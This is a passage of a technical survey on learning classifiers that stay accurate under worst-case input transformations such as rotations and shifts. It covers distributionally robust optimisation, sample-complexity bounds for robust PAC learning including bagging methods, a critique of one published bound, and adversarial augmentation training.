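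Birrell and Shen analyse an intermediate design in which moves within a radius δ incur no penalty and longer moves incur a penalty that grows with distance. The adversary goes beyond δ only if there is an especially damaging input just outside that radius. They cite earlier experiments in which training with such penalties gave better robustness than training with a hard limit.

### Reweighting inputs that already occur

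Other ambiguity sets measure distance with an *f-divergence*, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An f-divergence compares how much probability two distributions give to the same examples and ignores how far apart different examples are. Each distribution Q in the set reweights the examples in D, so an example with zero probability under D also has zero probability under Q. The weights average 1, and the divergence limits how much they may vary.

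If D produces only upright photographs, this adversary can't use tilted ones. In the earlier example with 100 images, it can give more weight to the five that the classifier misclassifies upright. It gains nothing from the nine that are classified correctly upright but misclassified at some tilt.

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves that with 0-1 loss this kind of DRO ranks classifiers exactly as ordinary risk does, as long as the largest reweighted risk is below 1. Because the 0-1 loss takes only two values, the adversary raises the weight of the examples that h gets wrong and lowers the weight of those it gets right. Varying the weights within either group would use up divergence without increasing the weighted error. The largest reweighted risk therefore depends only on the fraction of examples that h gets wrong,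 which is R(h).

For the χ² divergence, which limits the variance of the weights to some value v, this argument gives the largest reweighted risk as

R(h) + √( v·R(h)·(1 − R(h)) ),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies it with v = 1 to the two ImageNet networks that Engstrom and colleagues compared. The last column gives the errors they found by searching over rotations and shifts.

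| Training | Ordinary error | Worst reweighted error | Worst-case error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 34.0% | 81.4% | 67.1% |

The standard network still performs better under reweighting, as the theorem implies, but the other network performs slightly better under the search over transformations. Two classifiers with the same ordinary risk always have the same reweighted risk, but their worst-case risks can differ greatly.

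Hu and colleagues prove that this problem remains for a broad class of standard smooth training losses. If the learner can choose any measurable function and knows the true distribution, DRO with an f-divergence has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For restricted function classes and finite data with two labels, any stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the reweighted training problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, and they conclude that it may do more harm than good in classification. They recommend restricting the weights by structural assumptions about how the distribution can shift.

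Birrell and Shen combine moving and reweighting by letting the adversary first reweight the examples and then transport them. If the adversary can move each input x anywhere inside U(x) without penalty but nowhere else, each example's worst-case 0-1 loss is still 0 or 1, so the argument of Hu and colleagues applies with R_A(h) in place of R(h). For 0-1 loss, adding the reweighting therefore doesn't change which classifier is best, unless the combined risk reaches 1. The experiments that Birrell and Shen cite in favour of reweighting used smooth losses in training, where reweighting puts more weight on the altered inputs with the highest loss.

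### One transformation for the whole distribution

Fixed-transformation risk is also a DRO objective, with a smaller ambiguity set. We write a(D) for the distribution of (a(x), y) when (x, y) comes from D. Fixed-transformation risk is the largest ordinary risk over the set {a(D) : a in A}, which contains at most one distribution for each transformation. With five rotations, this set has at most five members. A moving rule assigns one of the five rotations to each image separately, so with 100 distinct images there are 5^100 rules. In the two-photograph example, flipping every image leaves D unchanged, so the smaller set contains only D.

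Montasser and colleagues present such sets as an alternative to describing shifts by a distance between distributions. The application may determine the family of transformations, such as the rotations a camera could undergo, or the designer may choose a broad family because the likely shifts are unknown.

For the second use, they cite a theorem by Brenier. Under mild assumptions, for any two distributions P and Q of inputs in d-dimensional space, there is a single map that turns P into Q. They conclude that an expressive enough family of transformations can address arbitrary *covariate shifts*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Brenier's theorem requires P to have a density, which rules out cases such as P putting all its probability on one point. Any map would send that point to a single point, so it couldn't spread the probability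 out.

The theorem also concerns only the inputs, not their labels. Suppose half the training photographs show cats and half show dogs, but cats make up 80% of the photographs the classifier is used on. Any map that produces the new distribution of photographs must turn some photographs of dogs into photographs of cats. In a(D), those photographs still have the label "dog", so the risk under a(D) is not the risk under the new conditions. If every input has one correct label and the map preserves it, the proportion of each label can't change. A family of label-preserving maps therefore covers shifts within each class, but a change in the class proportions also requires reweighting.

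Making A more general can also raise the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve. If A contains every map, only constant classifiers can have a worst-case risk below 1. When each input has one correct label, the same holds for fixed-transformation risk, because a single map can send every input to a point where the classifier gives the wrong label. The best classifier then always predicts the most common label. Rich families can also require much more data. Montasser and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension of the composed classifiers h(a(x)), which can be arbitrarily large even when H has VC dimension 1.

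### Statistical guarantees in 2025 and 2026

A bound on R_A(h) also bounds the error under any distribution in 𝒬_A. Much DRO theory instead protects against overfitting to a finite sample. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing guarantees require the radius of the ambiguity set to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Under that requirement, the protection against real shifts disappears as data accumulate. A fixed set of rotations doesn't shrink with the sample, so it fits the smaller body of work on ambiguity sets of fixed size.

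Birrell and Shen prove guarantees for fixed sample sizes that cover both hard norm balls and their softer versions. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the smallest achievable worst-case loss on n training examples exceeds its population value by 2Dₙ + ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²), where Dₙ measures the complexity of the class of losses. The same bound holds for the probability that it falls below the population value by that much. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, this bound is about 0.03%. The theorem assumes that the loss changes at a bounded rate as the input changes, so it applies to smooth training losses but not to the 0-1 loss.

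Stefansson and colleagues prove bounds for linear regression that hold for every order p from 2 to infinity. If the radius shrinks at a suitable rate, the average squared prediction error on the training inputs falls in proportion to 1/√n, or 1/n under stronger conditions on the data, so the shared budget and the fixed budget per input have the same rates in this problem. The bounds apply to prediction error without any shift.

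Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss on a particular target distribution after training on another. For a W₁ ball of radius r around the training distribution, the bound is the sum of three terms:

- L times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the input
- a penalty for robustness, which grows with r
- a remainder that doesn't depend on r, which includes the sampling error

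If the target is at distance 1 and r is 0.6, the first term is 0.4L, compared with L for ordinary training. Increasing r to 1 removes the first term but raises the penalty. Earlier bounds only got worse as r increased, so they gave no reason to choose a larger ambiguity set. Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which sets a target for the expected loss and limits how fast the loss may rise above it as the distribution moves away from the training data. They find that DRO has an advantage when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated.

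## How many examples does a guarantee on worst-case error need?

Like ordinary error, worst-case error is usually lower on the training examples than on new ones. Let R̂_A(h) be the *worst-case training error*, the fraction of the n training examples that h misclassifies under at least one transformation in A. A guarantee has to limit how far R_A(h) can exceed R̂_A(h).

### Finite classes

For a single classifier fixed before anyone looks at the data, the worst-case loss on a random example is 0 or 1, like the ordinary loss. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its expectation. Here it gives

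P( R_A(h) − R̂_A(h) ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

If H is finite, the probability that this happens for at least one member is at most |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_A(h) ≤ R̂_A(h) + √( (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.029. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 84,000 examples.

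The last term doesn't depend on A, so it is the same for five rotations as for infinitely many. A larger family can raise the bound only by raising R̂_A(h). The argument also works for families without the identity and for transformations that change labels.

The earlier bound for a class with a perfect member also holds for worst-case risk. If some member of H has a worst-case risk of 0, the same log(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the worst-case risk of every classifier with R̂_A(h) = 0 at or below ε.

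These bounds require the true value of R̂_A(h). A search that misses harmful transformations, as the gradient search did in tests by Engstrom and colleagues, underestimates it, so adding the square-root term to the result does not give a valid bound.

### A limited number of versions per input

When H is infinite, we count the error patterns its classifiers can produce instead of the classifiers themselves. On n examples, each classifier produces a string of n losses, each 0 or 1. With ordinary loss and two labels, H produces exactly as many of these strings as labellings of the n inputs, so its VC dimension limits both numbers. With worst-case loss, a classifier's string depends on the labels it gives to every version of every input.

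Suppose each input has at most k versions, so that n examples have at most kn versions between them. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N points in at most (eN/d)^d ways if N is at least d. The class therefore produces at most (ekn/d)^d strings of worst-case losses. If the worst-case losses shatter n examples, all 2^n strings occur, so

2^n ≤ (ekn/d)^d.

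The left side grows exponentially in n and the right side only polynomially, so n is at most of order d log k when k is at least 2. Solving the inequality numerically bounds n by about 6.5d for the five rotations of Wang and colleagues, and by just under 15d for the 775 rotations and shifts in the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues, so 155 times as many versions little more than doubles the bound.

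Thresholds on a line have d = 1, so with five versions of each number the worst-case losses have VC dimension at most 6. With 10,000 examples, this raises Sutherland's bound on the expected gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 10.

The usual learning method in this theory is *robust empirical risk minimisation* (robust ERM), which picks a member of H with the lowest worst-case training error. If some member of H has a worst-case risk of 0, then d log(k)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for robust ERM to reach a worst-case risk of ε. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, credits this guarantee to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour.

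### Why the best member of H may be impossible to find

The bound of order d log k becomes useless as k grows without limit. An example shows that no better analysis can fix this for learners that must output a member of H.

Suppose there are 20 photographs of cats, each with a very large set of altered versions. H contains one classifier for every way of choosing ten of the 20 photographs, which makes 184,756 classifiers. Each classifier labels one altered version of each of its ten photographs "dog" and everything else "cat". No two classifiers label the same altered version "dog".

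The VC dimension of H is 1. To shatter two inputs, H would need two classifiers that both output "dog" on the first input and disagree on the second, but for any given input, at most one classifier in H outputs "dog". The worst-case losses, however, shatter any ten of the photographs, because for every subset of the ten, some classifier is weak on exactly the photographs in that subset.

Now let D be uniform over ten of the photographs, and let the true rule be the classifier that is weak only on the other ten, so that its worst-case risk is 0. A proper learner that has seen five different photographs is in the same position as in the earlier example with the numbers from 1 to 20. It must output a classifier with ten weaknesses, but the data don't show which of the 15 unseen photographs can occur, so its expected worst-case risk is at least one third.

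With 4n photographs in place of 20, the expected worst-case risk after n examples is still at least one third, so no sample size that depends only on the VC dimension, ε and δ is enough for proper learners. The bound for finite classes still holds, but log|H| grows roughly in proportion to the number of photographs. Montasser reports that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved a stronger result in 2019. There are single classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn for some perturbation sets, however much data it has.

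An improper learner can return a majority vote of any three different members of H. No two members output "dog" on the same input, so the vote is always "cat" and its worst-case risk on the cats is 0.

### The 2019 bound for improper learners

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also proved that improper learners can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension d and every choice of perturbation sets. Their method uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones handled badly. Their bound on the number of examples grows with d·d*, up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the *dual VC dimension*.

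The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of classifiers and inputs. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers such that, for every subset of the set, there is an input that the classifiers in that subset label 1 and the rest label 0. In the cat example, d* is 1, because no two classifiers label the same input "dog". For half-spaces, which label points by which side of a plane they are on, d* equals d. In general, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit. A class with d = 10 can therefore have d* = 2,047, making the product of d and d* 20,470.

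The 2019 method is also very slow. Montasser says it calls robust ERM on the order of n^d times, which is 10^30 for 1,000 examples and d = 10.

### Bagging robust classifiers

Two preprints from August and September 2026 remove the factor d* from the number of examples needed. The earlier one, by Montasser, uses *bagging*, a method from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote. Each training run picks a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and applies robust ERM to them.

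Suppose there are two labels and some member of H has a worst-case risk of 0, which theorists call the *realisable* case. Montasser proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case risk of the vote is then at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / n.

The perturbation sets may be of any size, so this bound also removes the factor log k from the result for k versions.

The proof shows why voting helps. For any fixed rule φ that replaces each input x with one of its permitted versions, predicting y from φ(x) is an ordinary classification problem, and the classifiers h(φ(x)) have VC dimension at most d. Robust ERM correctly classifies every permitted version of each training example x, including φ(x). By ordinary learning theory, classifiers it trains on random samples therefore seldom misclassify φ(x) for a new x.

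The rule φ may depend on D and on the learning method, but not on the particular training sample. Montasser chooses φ(x) to be, almost exactly, the version of x that the largest share of possible training runs would misclassify. If only a small share of runs misclassify that version, the same is true of every other version, and a majority vote classifies them all correctly. Montasser proves that this holds for all inputs except a fraction of order d/n.

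The argument fails for a single classifier because the adversary sees that classifier before choosing a version of x, so φ would depend on the training sample. In the cat example, each classifier misclassifies versions of some photographs, but no two classifiers misclassify the same version.

Bagging needs a number of training runs of order d* + log(1/δ), so the computation still depends on the dual dimension d*. Montasser proves that this dependence is unavoidable for methods that learn about H only through calls to robust ERM. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any method that makes fewer than d* calls can, with probability at least 1/3, return a classifier whose worst-case risk is above 1/5, however many examples it has. For d = 10, avoiding this failure takes at least 2,047 calls. Montasser notes that in ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough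 to reach the best possible rate.

The lower bound uses a pair of inputs with opposite correct labels. If the method has received fewer than d* classifiers, Montasser's construction always contains such a pair for which each of these classifiers gives both inputs the same label. Random relabelling of the inputs hides which one is which. However the method combines its classifiers, they contain almost no information for telling the two inputs apart.

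### A counting proof with the same rate

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reached the same realisable bound independently and slightly later. Their method, *binomial bagging*, keeps each training example with probability 1/2, applies robust ERM to the kept examples, and averages the answers over all 2^n possible subsets. In the realisable case, the final label is the majority answer across the subsets.

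They bound the number of *leave-one-out* mistakes. For each training example i, train the vote on the other n − 1 examples and check whether some version of example i deceives it. Let q be the number of examples for which this happens, and let zᵢ be a version that deceives the vote. The proof counts subsets in two ways:

1. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of those lead to a classifier that is wrong on zᵢ. At least a quarter of all subsets are therefore wrong on zᵢ. Since this is true for each of the q examples, at least one subset in 16 must be wrong on at least q/5 of the zᵢ.
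2. A subset that contains example i is never wrong on zᵢ, because robust ERM classifies every version of its training examples correctly. All subsets with the same pattern of at least q/5 errors must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets can do so.

By Sauer's lemma, the number of possible error patterns is at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d. Together, the two counts give

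2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows much faster than the right, and the inequality fails once q exceeds 60d. So q is at most 60d, however large n is.

A left-out example is statistically no different from a fresh one, so the expected worst-case risk of the vote after training on n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 6%. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply the method to the first k examples for many values of k and take a majority vote of the results.

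Their main theorem also covers the *agnostic* case, in which H may contain no perfect classifier. If R* is the lowest worst-case risk that members of H can reach or approach, the worst-case risk of their classifier is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R* + C( √( R*·(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n )

for some constant C. For a fixed δ, an excess risk of ε takes a number of examples of order d/ε² in general, or d/ε if R* is 0. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because the case in which each input has only itself as a permitted version is ordinary learning, where matching lower bounds are known. Montasser also gives an agnostic bound, but it contains additional logarithmic factors.

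A simple majority vote is too crude for the agnostic case because it discards how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri average the votes from many initial stretches into a score between 0 and 1. They use a separate third of the data to choose the threshold above which the classifier outputs 1.

### When a proper learner can succeed

Some classes contain a good enough substitute for the majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the *projection number*, which is the smallest whole number p ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of members of H (repeats allowed), some member of H matches the majority vote on every input where less than a fraction 1/p of the collection disagrees with that vote.

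In the realisable case, a proper learner then needs a number of examples of order

(p·d·log p + log(1/δ)) / ε,

whatever the perturbation sets. In the cat example, p is 184,756, the number of classifiers in H. If all of them vote, only one dissents on any input, but no member of H answers "cat" everywhere. The bound is then too large to be useful, as it must be for a class on which proper learners do badly.

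### Assumptions and cost of the new bounds

Hanneke and Shaeiri report that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when each is judged on its worst-case distribution. For a particular distribution, robust learning can take many more examples, and they cite earlier work that proves this for one model of the data. The bound also measures risk relative to R*, which can be much higher than the lowest ordinary risk in H.

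The guarantees assume that there are two labels and that the learner knows the perturbation sets in advance. Robust ERM must give the same output every time it receives the same data, and in binomial bagging the order of the examples must not matter. Hanneke and Shaeiri also assume that the losses and scores in their proof are measurable, which doesn't follow from a finite VC dimension.

Like ordinary VC bounds, these bounds are uninformative for large neural networks when d exceeds the number of examples n. In that case 60d/n is above 1, and the risk can't exceed 1 anyway.

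Exact binomial bagging is also impossible to run on realistic datasets, since it needs about 10^30 calls to robust ERM for only 100 examples. For the realisable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri give a version that samples the subsets at random. It needs on the order of d* + log(n/δ) calls for each of about 3n/4 initial stretches of the data. Montasser's method needs only about d* + log(1/δ) calls in total. Both methods can run their calls in parallel, which is impossible in general for boosting.

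Each call to robust ERM is a hard problem. Both proofs of the realisable bound depend on robust ERM classifying every permitted version of its training examples correctly. Training a neural network on altered images only approximates this, because the search for harmful versions can miss some and the training may not reach the lowest possible error. Neither paper tests its method on data, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among approximately trained networks improves worst-case error in practice.

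According to both papers, language models helped develop the ideas and proofs. Two different arguments now support the realisable bound, but only Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof supports the optimal agnostic rate.

### One transformation for every input

Fixed-transformation risk allows a simpler analysis, because its maximum lies outside the expectation. For a fixed transformation a, the function that sends x to h(a(x)) is just another classifier. Let H∘A be the class of all such composed classifiers, with h in H and a in A. Montasser and colleagues study the learner that picks the h in H whose largest training error over A is lowest, where each transformation applies to all training examples at once. They prove that a number of examples of order

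(VC dimension of H∘A + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to bring its fixed-transformation risk within ε of the lowest that H allows.

The proof applies an ordinary VC bound to H∘A. With enough examples, the training error of every composed classifier is within ε/2 of its true error. Let h* be the best member of H (or one arbitrarily close to the best) and ĥ the learner's choice. The risk of ĥ is at most its largest training error plus ε/2. That training error is no higher than the largest training error of h*, which is at most the risk of h* plus ε/2.

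If A has k members, the VC dimension of H∘A is at most of order d + log k, compared with d log k for worst-case losses. For each of the k choices of a, H gives at most (en/d)^d labellings of the n transformed inputs, so H∘A gives at most k(en/d)^d labellings. For worst-case losses, the corresponding bound is (enk/d)^d. With d = 10 and k = 775, the first bound limits the VC dimension to 46 and the second to 149.

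For finite H, though, the simplest bound is looser for fixed-transformation risk than for worst-case error. The worst-case bound at the start of this section has no term for k. For fixed-transformation risk, the union bound must cover every pair of a classifier and a transformation, which adds log k to log|H|. With a million classifiers, 775 transformations and 10,000 examples, this raises the bound's extra term from 0.029 to 0.034.

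Proper learners can again need many examples even when H has a small VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues show that, for every k, there is a class H of VC dimension 1 and a family A for which H∘A has dimension at least k. In these cases, every proper learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to the dimension of H∘A. They leave open whether improper learners can do better.

The 2026 bounds give a partial answer. If A is finite or countable and some h in H has a fixed-transformation risk of 0, its worst-case risk is also 0, because a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero. With on the order of d/ε examples, bagging then reaches a worst-case risk of ε, and so a fixed-transformation risk of at most ε. When no member of H is perfect, the 2026 bounds are less helpful, because they bound the error relative to the lowest worst-case risk in H, which can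 be much higher than the lowest fixed-transformation risk.

### Linear transformations

For some infinite families A, H∘A contains no classifiers outside H. Suppose every classifier in H applies a linear map W to the input and then some function f to the result, and H allows every possible W and f of the right size. If a transformation a in A is also linear, applying a and then W is the same as applying a single linear map, so h(a(x)) is already in H. The VC dimension of H∘A is therefore at most that of H, whatever linear transformations A contains.

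Many image transformations are linear in the pixel values. For example, each pixel in a rotated image is a weighted average of pixels in the original. Shifts, masks and the texture cut-offs of Wang and colleagues are also linear. The photographic negative 1 − x is not linear, because it adds a constant, but the same argument covers it if the network's first layer can also add constants.

Montasser and colleagues apply this result to a wide range of networks, including convolutional ones. The argument works directly for networks whose first layer can be any linear map. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, and a rotation followed by a convolutional layer is generally not another convolutional layer. For convolutional networks, H∘A can therefore contain classifiers outside H, and the argument above doesn't bound the dimension of H∘A.

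### Known transformations and unknown distributions

Montasser and colleagues need a number of examples that grows only with log k. This is possible only because the learner knows all k transformations and can turn one example into k. *Multi-distribution learning* studies a harder problem, in which a classifier must do well on k arbitrary distributions and the learner has to collect examples from each. The number of examples then grows in proportion to k. Montasser and colleagues attribute the smaller number to knowing the transformations and don't claim a better method for the general problem.

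For example, suppose a hospital has five scanners that differ only in contrast, by known amounts. It can scan each patient once and compute the other four images. If nobody knows how the scanners differ, the hospital needs images from all five.

### Testing a bound based on changes in output

In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues propose a bound on worst-case risk that uses only the ordinary training error and the amount by which transformations change the network's output. Let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the categories, and let xᵢ′ be the permitted version of xᵢ for which the correct category gets the lowest probability. Under several assumptions, their Theorem 5.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

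R_A(h) ≤ ordinary training error + Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ + φ.

The term φ measures the complexity of the class. For a finite class, it equals the square-root term in the first bound of this section. The theorem motivates their training method, which penalises changes in the network's output, but the theorem has three weaknesses.

The first concerns assumption A5, which requires the transformed distribution with the highest true risk to also have the highest training error. For finite classes, this assumption is unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound apply directly to worst-case losses.

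For infinite classes, the main difficulty is that worst-case losses can be far more complex than ordinary losses, as in the cat example. A5 hides this difficulty because Wang and colleagues let φ depend on the complexity of the ordinary losses. They accept that A5 appears very strong and defend it by pointing to the practical success of adversarial training. Montasser cites experiments in which adversarial training gave a low worst-case error on the training data but a high one on fresh data, which is evidence against this defense.

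The second weakness is that the sum over training examples is not divided by n, although the training error is an average. With n = 10,000 images and an average change of 0.01 per image, the sum is 100, which is uninformative as a bound on a probability. Dividing by n would reduce this term to 0.01. The inequality still holds without the division, but the bound is below 1 only if the average change is less than 1/n.

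The most serious problem is in assumption A6. As printed, it requires f's output for the correct category to be at least 1 for every permitted version of every sample. The paper defines f as the output of a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, so this output would have to be exactly 1. A softmax with finite logits can't produce that when there is more than one category. Even if it could, the training error and all the changes in output would be 0, so the penalty would not affect the bound.

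Without such a condition, small changes in output don't guarantee few errors. If a network choosing between two categories gives the correct one a probability of 0.501 on x and 0.499 on a(x), its answer changes from right to wrong, but ‖f(x) − f(a(x))‖₁ is only 0.004.

A margin repairs the argument. Let the margin on x be the probability of the correct category minus the highest probability of any other. If the margin on x is at least γ and the network misclassifies a(x), the two outputs must differ by at least γ in ℓ1 distance. For any γ above 0, this gives

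R̂_A(h) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + (1/(γn)) Σᵢ max over a in A of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(a(xᵢ))‖₁.

Adding the square-root term for finite classes turns this into a bound on R_A(h). Suppose 3% of 10,000 training images have a margin below 0.2, and the largest change in output for each image averages 0.01. With a million classifiers and δ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.029, so the worst-case risk is at most about 11%. When A is small enough to check every version of each image, computing R̂_A(h) directly always gives a bound at least as good. The bound based on output changes is mainly useful as a guide to training, because gradient methods can reduce those changes but can't be applied to a count of errors.

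Wang and colleagues also give a version (Lemma 5.2) for training on only the two most extreme transformations, such as rotations by 0 and 60 degrees. It uses all the assumptions of Theorem 5.1 and a similar undivided sum, so it has the same problems. The paper's experiments don't depend on either result.

For infinite classes, a sound bound must measure the complexity of the worst-case losses themselves. Khim and Loh do this in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* for linear classifiers and neural networks when an adversary can move each input by a limited distance. They replace each classifier's scoring function with a transformed function whose ordinary risk is at least the original's worst-case risk, and then bound the Rademacher complexity of the transformed functions. This gives error rates of the same order as for ordinary risk.

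## How does adversarial augmentation train for it, and how well does it work?

The guarantees for robust ERM assume a learner that finds the lowest worst-case training error in its hypothesis class. For neural networks, practitioners approximate this with *adversarial augmentation*, which searches for the transformed copy of each image on which the current network performs worst, then trains on that copy. Random augmentation differs only in picking the copy at random.

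### The training loop

Each step begins with a small batch of labelled examples and the network's current weights θ. For every example (x, y) in the batch, the program does the following:

1. It applies every transformation in A to x, or k randomly drawn ones if A is too large.
2. It runs the network on each transformed copy and computes the loss.
3. It keeps the copy with the highest loss and discards the others.

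The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the copies it kept. It has to repeat the search whenever an example comes up again, because the most harmful transformation changes as the network learns. If the search covers all of A, the quantity that training reduces is

(1/n) Σᵢ max over a in A of L(θ; a(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The update treats the chosen transformation as fixed, although the choice depends on the weights. This is correct as long as one transformed copy has a strictly higher loss than the others. That copy still has the highest loss after a small enough change in the weights, so the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient of that copy's loss.

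L is usually the *cross-entropy loss*, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. If the network misclassifies a transformed copy, p is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The worst-case training error is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by log 2. For example, an average loss of 0.05 means a worst-case training error of at most about 7.2%. The bound holds only if the search finds the true maximum loss for each example.

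With more than two categories, the network may classify the copy with the highest loss correctly and another copy incorrectly. Suppose the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.40 on one copy and no other digit more than 0.10. On a second copy, it gives the correct digit 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. The first copy has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), so the program trains on it, even though the network misclassifies only the second. With two categories this can't happen, because a lower probability for the correct category always means a higher one for the other.

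### How to search, and what it costs

Ordinary training needs one forward pass per example to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the weight updates. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and trained on the worst, which takes ten forward passes and one backward pass. They estimated that this requires roughly six times as much computation as ordinary training. If every pass takes the same amount of computation, trying the five rotations used by Wang and colleagues would triple the computation of ordinary training, and searching the full grid of 775 rotations and shifts would multiply it by almost 400.

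A grid search is possible only because three numbers describe each of these transformations: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. An adversary who changes pixels directly has 3,072 numbers to choose for a CIFAR-10 image, and even two options for each would give 2^3072 combinations. Researchers therefore have to follow the gradient when searching for pixel changes, and earlier work found that this reliably finds changes with a high loss. For rotations and shifts, gradient search often stops at one of many low peaks in the loss. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues saw fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives little direction.

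Ten random draws are a weak test of a finished network, but they can still be useful in training. Suppose 1% of the permitted transformations make the network misclassify a certain image, and these have the highest losses. A single random draw finds one of them 1% of the time, and the worst of ten draws is one of them 9.6% of the time. The network trains on misclassified copies of that image almost ten times as often as under random augmentation, and training repeats the search on every pass through the data.

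Gradient search can also work in training, despite its failures in testing. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* reports that training on transformations found by five gradient steps from a random starting point was more efficient than training on the worst of 10 or even 20 random draws. Going from 10 draws to 20 took about three times the training time and brought diminishing returns.

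### When random augmentation has the same aim

Random augmentation reduces the average loss over the transformations, but the classifier with the lowest average error may not have the lowest worst-case error. Suppose H contains two classifiers for images that can appear in five positions. The first misclassifies 12% of the images in all five positions and classifies the rest correctly in every position, so its average and worst-case errors are both 12%. The second misclassifies 40% of the images, each in exactly one position, so its average error is 8% and its worst-case error is 40%. Minimising the average error selects the second classifier, even though the first has the lower worst-case error.

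The two aims agree when some classifier in H is right on every transformed copy of every training example. The lowest average 0-1 loss over all copies is then zero, so any learner that reaches it makes no error on any copy, and its worst-case training error is also zero. Montasser and colleagues use this fact for fixed-transformation risk. If some member of H has no error under any transformation in a finite A, one run of empirical risk minimisation on all the transformed copies is enough. Boosting can replace that run with many smaller ones, each on a sample of size proportional to the VC dimension of H. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. For 10,000 images and 24 transformations, the natural logarithm is about 12.

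The agreement holds only for exact minimisation over every copy. A limited number of random draws can miss a rare harmful transformation, and two classifiers that are both perfect on the transformed training set can still differ on new images. Montasser and colleagues warn that minimising the average can give a bad classifier if no member of H is perfect on all the copies.

### Adding a penalty for changed outputs

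A common variant adds an alignment penalty, like those in the tests of invariance described earlier. If x′ is the transformed copy and the penalty is the squared distance, the loss for one example becomes

L(θ; x′, y) + λ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

where f gives the network's logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program can choose x′ as the copy with the highest classification loss or as the one whose output differs most from f(x). The penalty itself needs no label. If λ is too large, as Wang and colleagues point out, training drives the network towards giving every image the same output, which makes the penalty zero but is useless for classification.

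Wang and colleagues call this combination *regularized worst-case augmentation*. They used a version that needs less computation in those tests of invariance. It trains only on the original image and one fixed extreme transformation, so it involves no search. They call the two extremes *vertices* and assume that no other pair of transformations in the family gives output distributions farther apart.

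Choosing the vertices requires knowing the family of transformations, and a family of rotations through the full circle has no obvious extremes. Good performance at both extremes also doesn't guarantee good performance in between, since a network could classify a digit correctly when it is upright and at 60 degrees but misclassify it at 30. In the invariance tests, networks trained this way classified nearly all MNIST digits correctly at all five angles, but only about half of the CIFAR-10 images.

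Wang and colleagues report that the two-vertex method often beat worst-case augmentation across six combinations of dataset and transformation family. However, the worst-case method in that comparison had no penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the fixed extremes or the penalty caused the improvement.

### A game for fixed-transformation risk

Adversarial augmentation picks a transformation separately for each image, which is more than fixed-transformation risk requires. A simple way to try to lower that risk is to repeatedly find the transformation with the highest error and train on it alone, but the same failures can recur. A classifier trained only on tilted images may fail on upright ones, and training it only on upright ones may make it fail on tilted ones again.

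Montasser and colleagues avoid this with a method called *multiplicative weights*, which keeps a weight for every transformation:

1. Start with equal weights on all k transformations.
2. Draw a training set by repeatedly picking a random training example and a transformation, with probabilities given by the weights. Run ordinary empirical risk minimisation on it to get a classifier.
3. Increase the relative weight of the transformations under which this classifier errs most on the original training sample.
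4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 8 ln(k)/ε² rounds in total.

The final predictor classifies each new input with a classifier picked at random from these rounds. If the original sample is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor's error under every transformation is at most ε above the lowest fixed-transformation risk in H.

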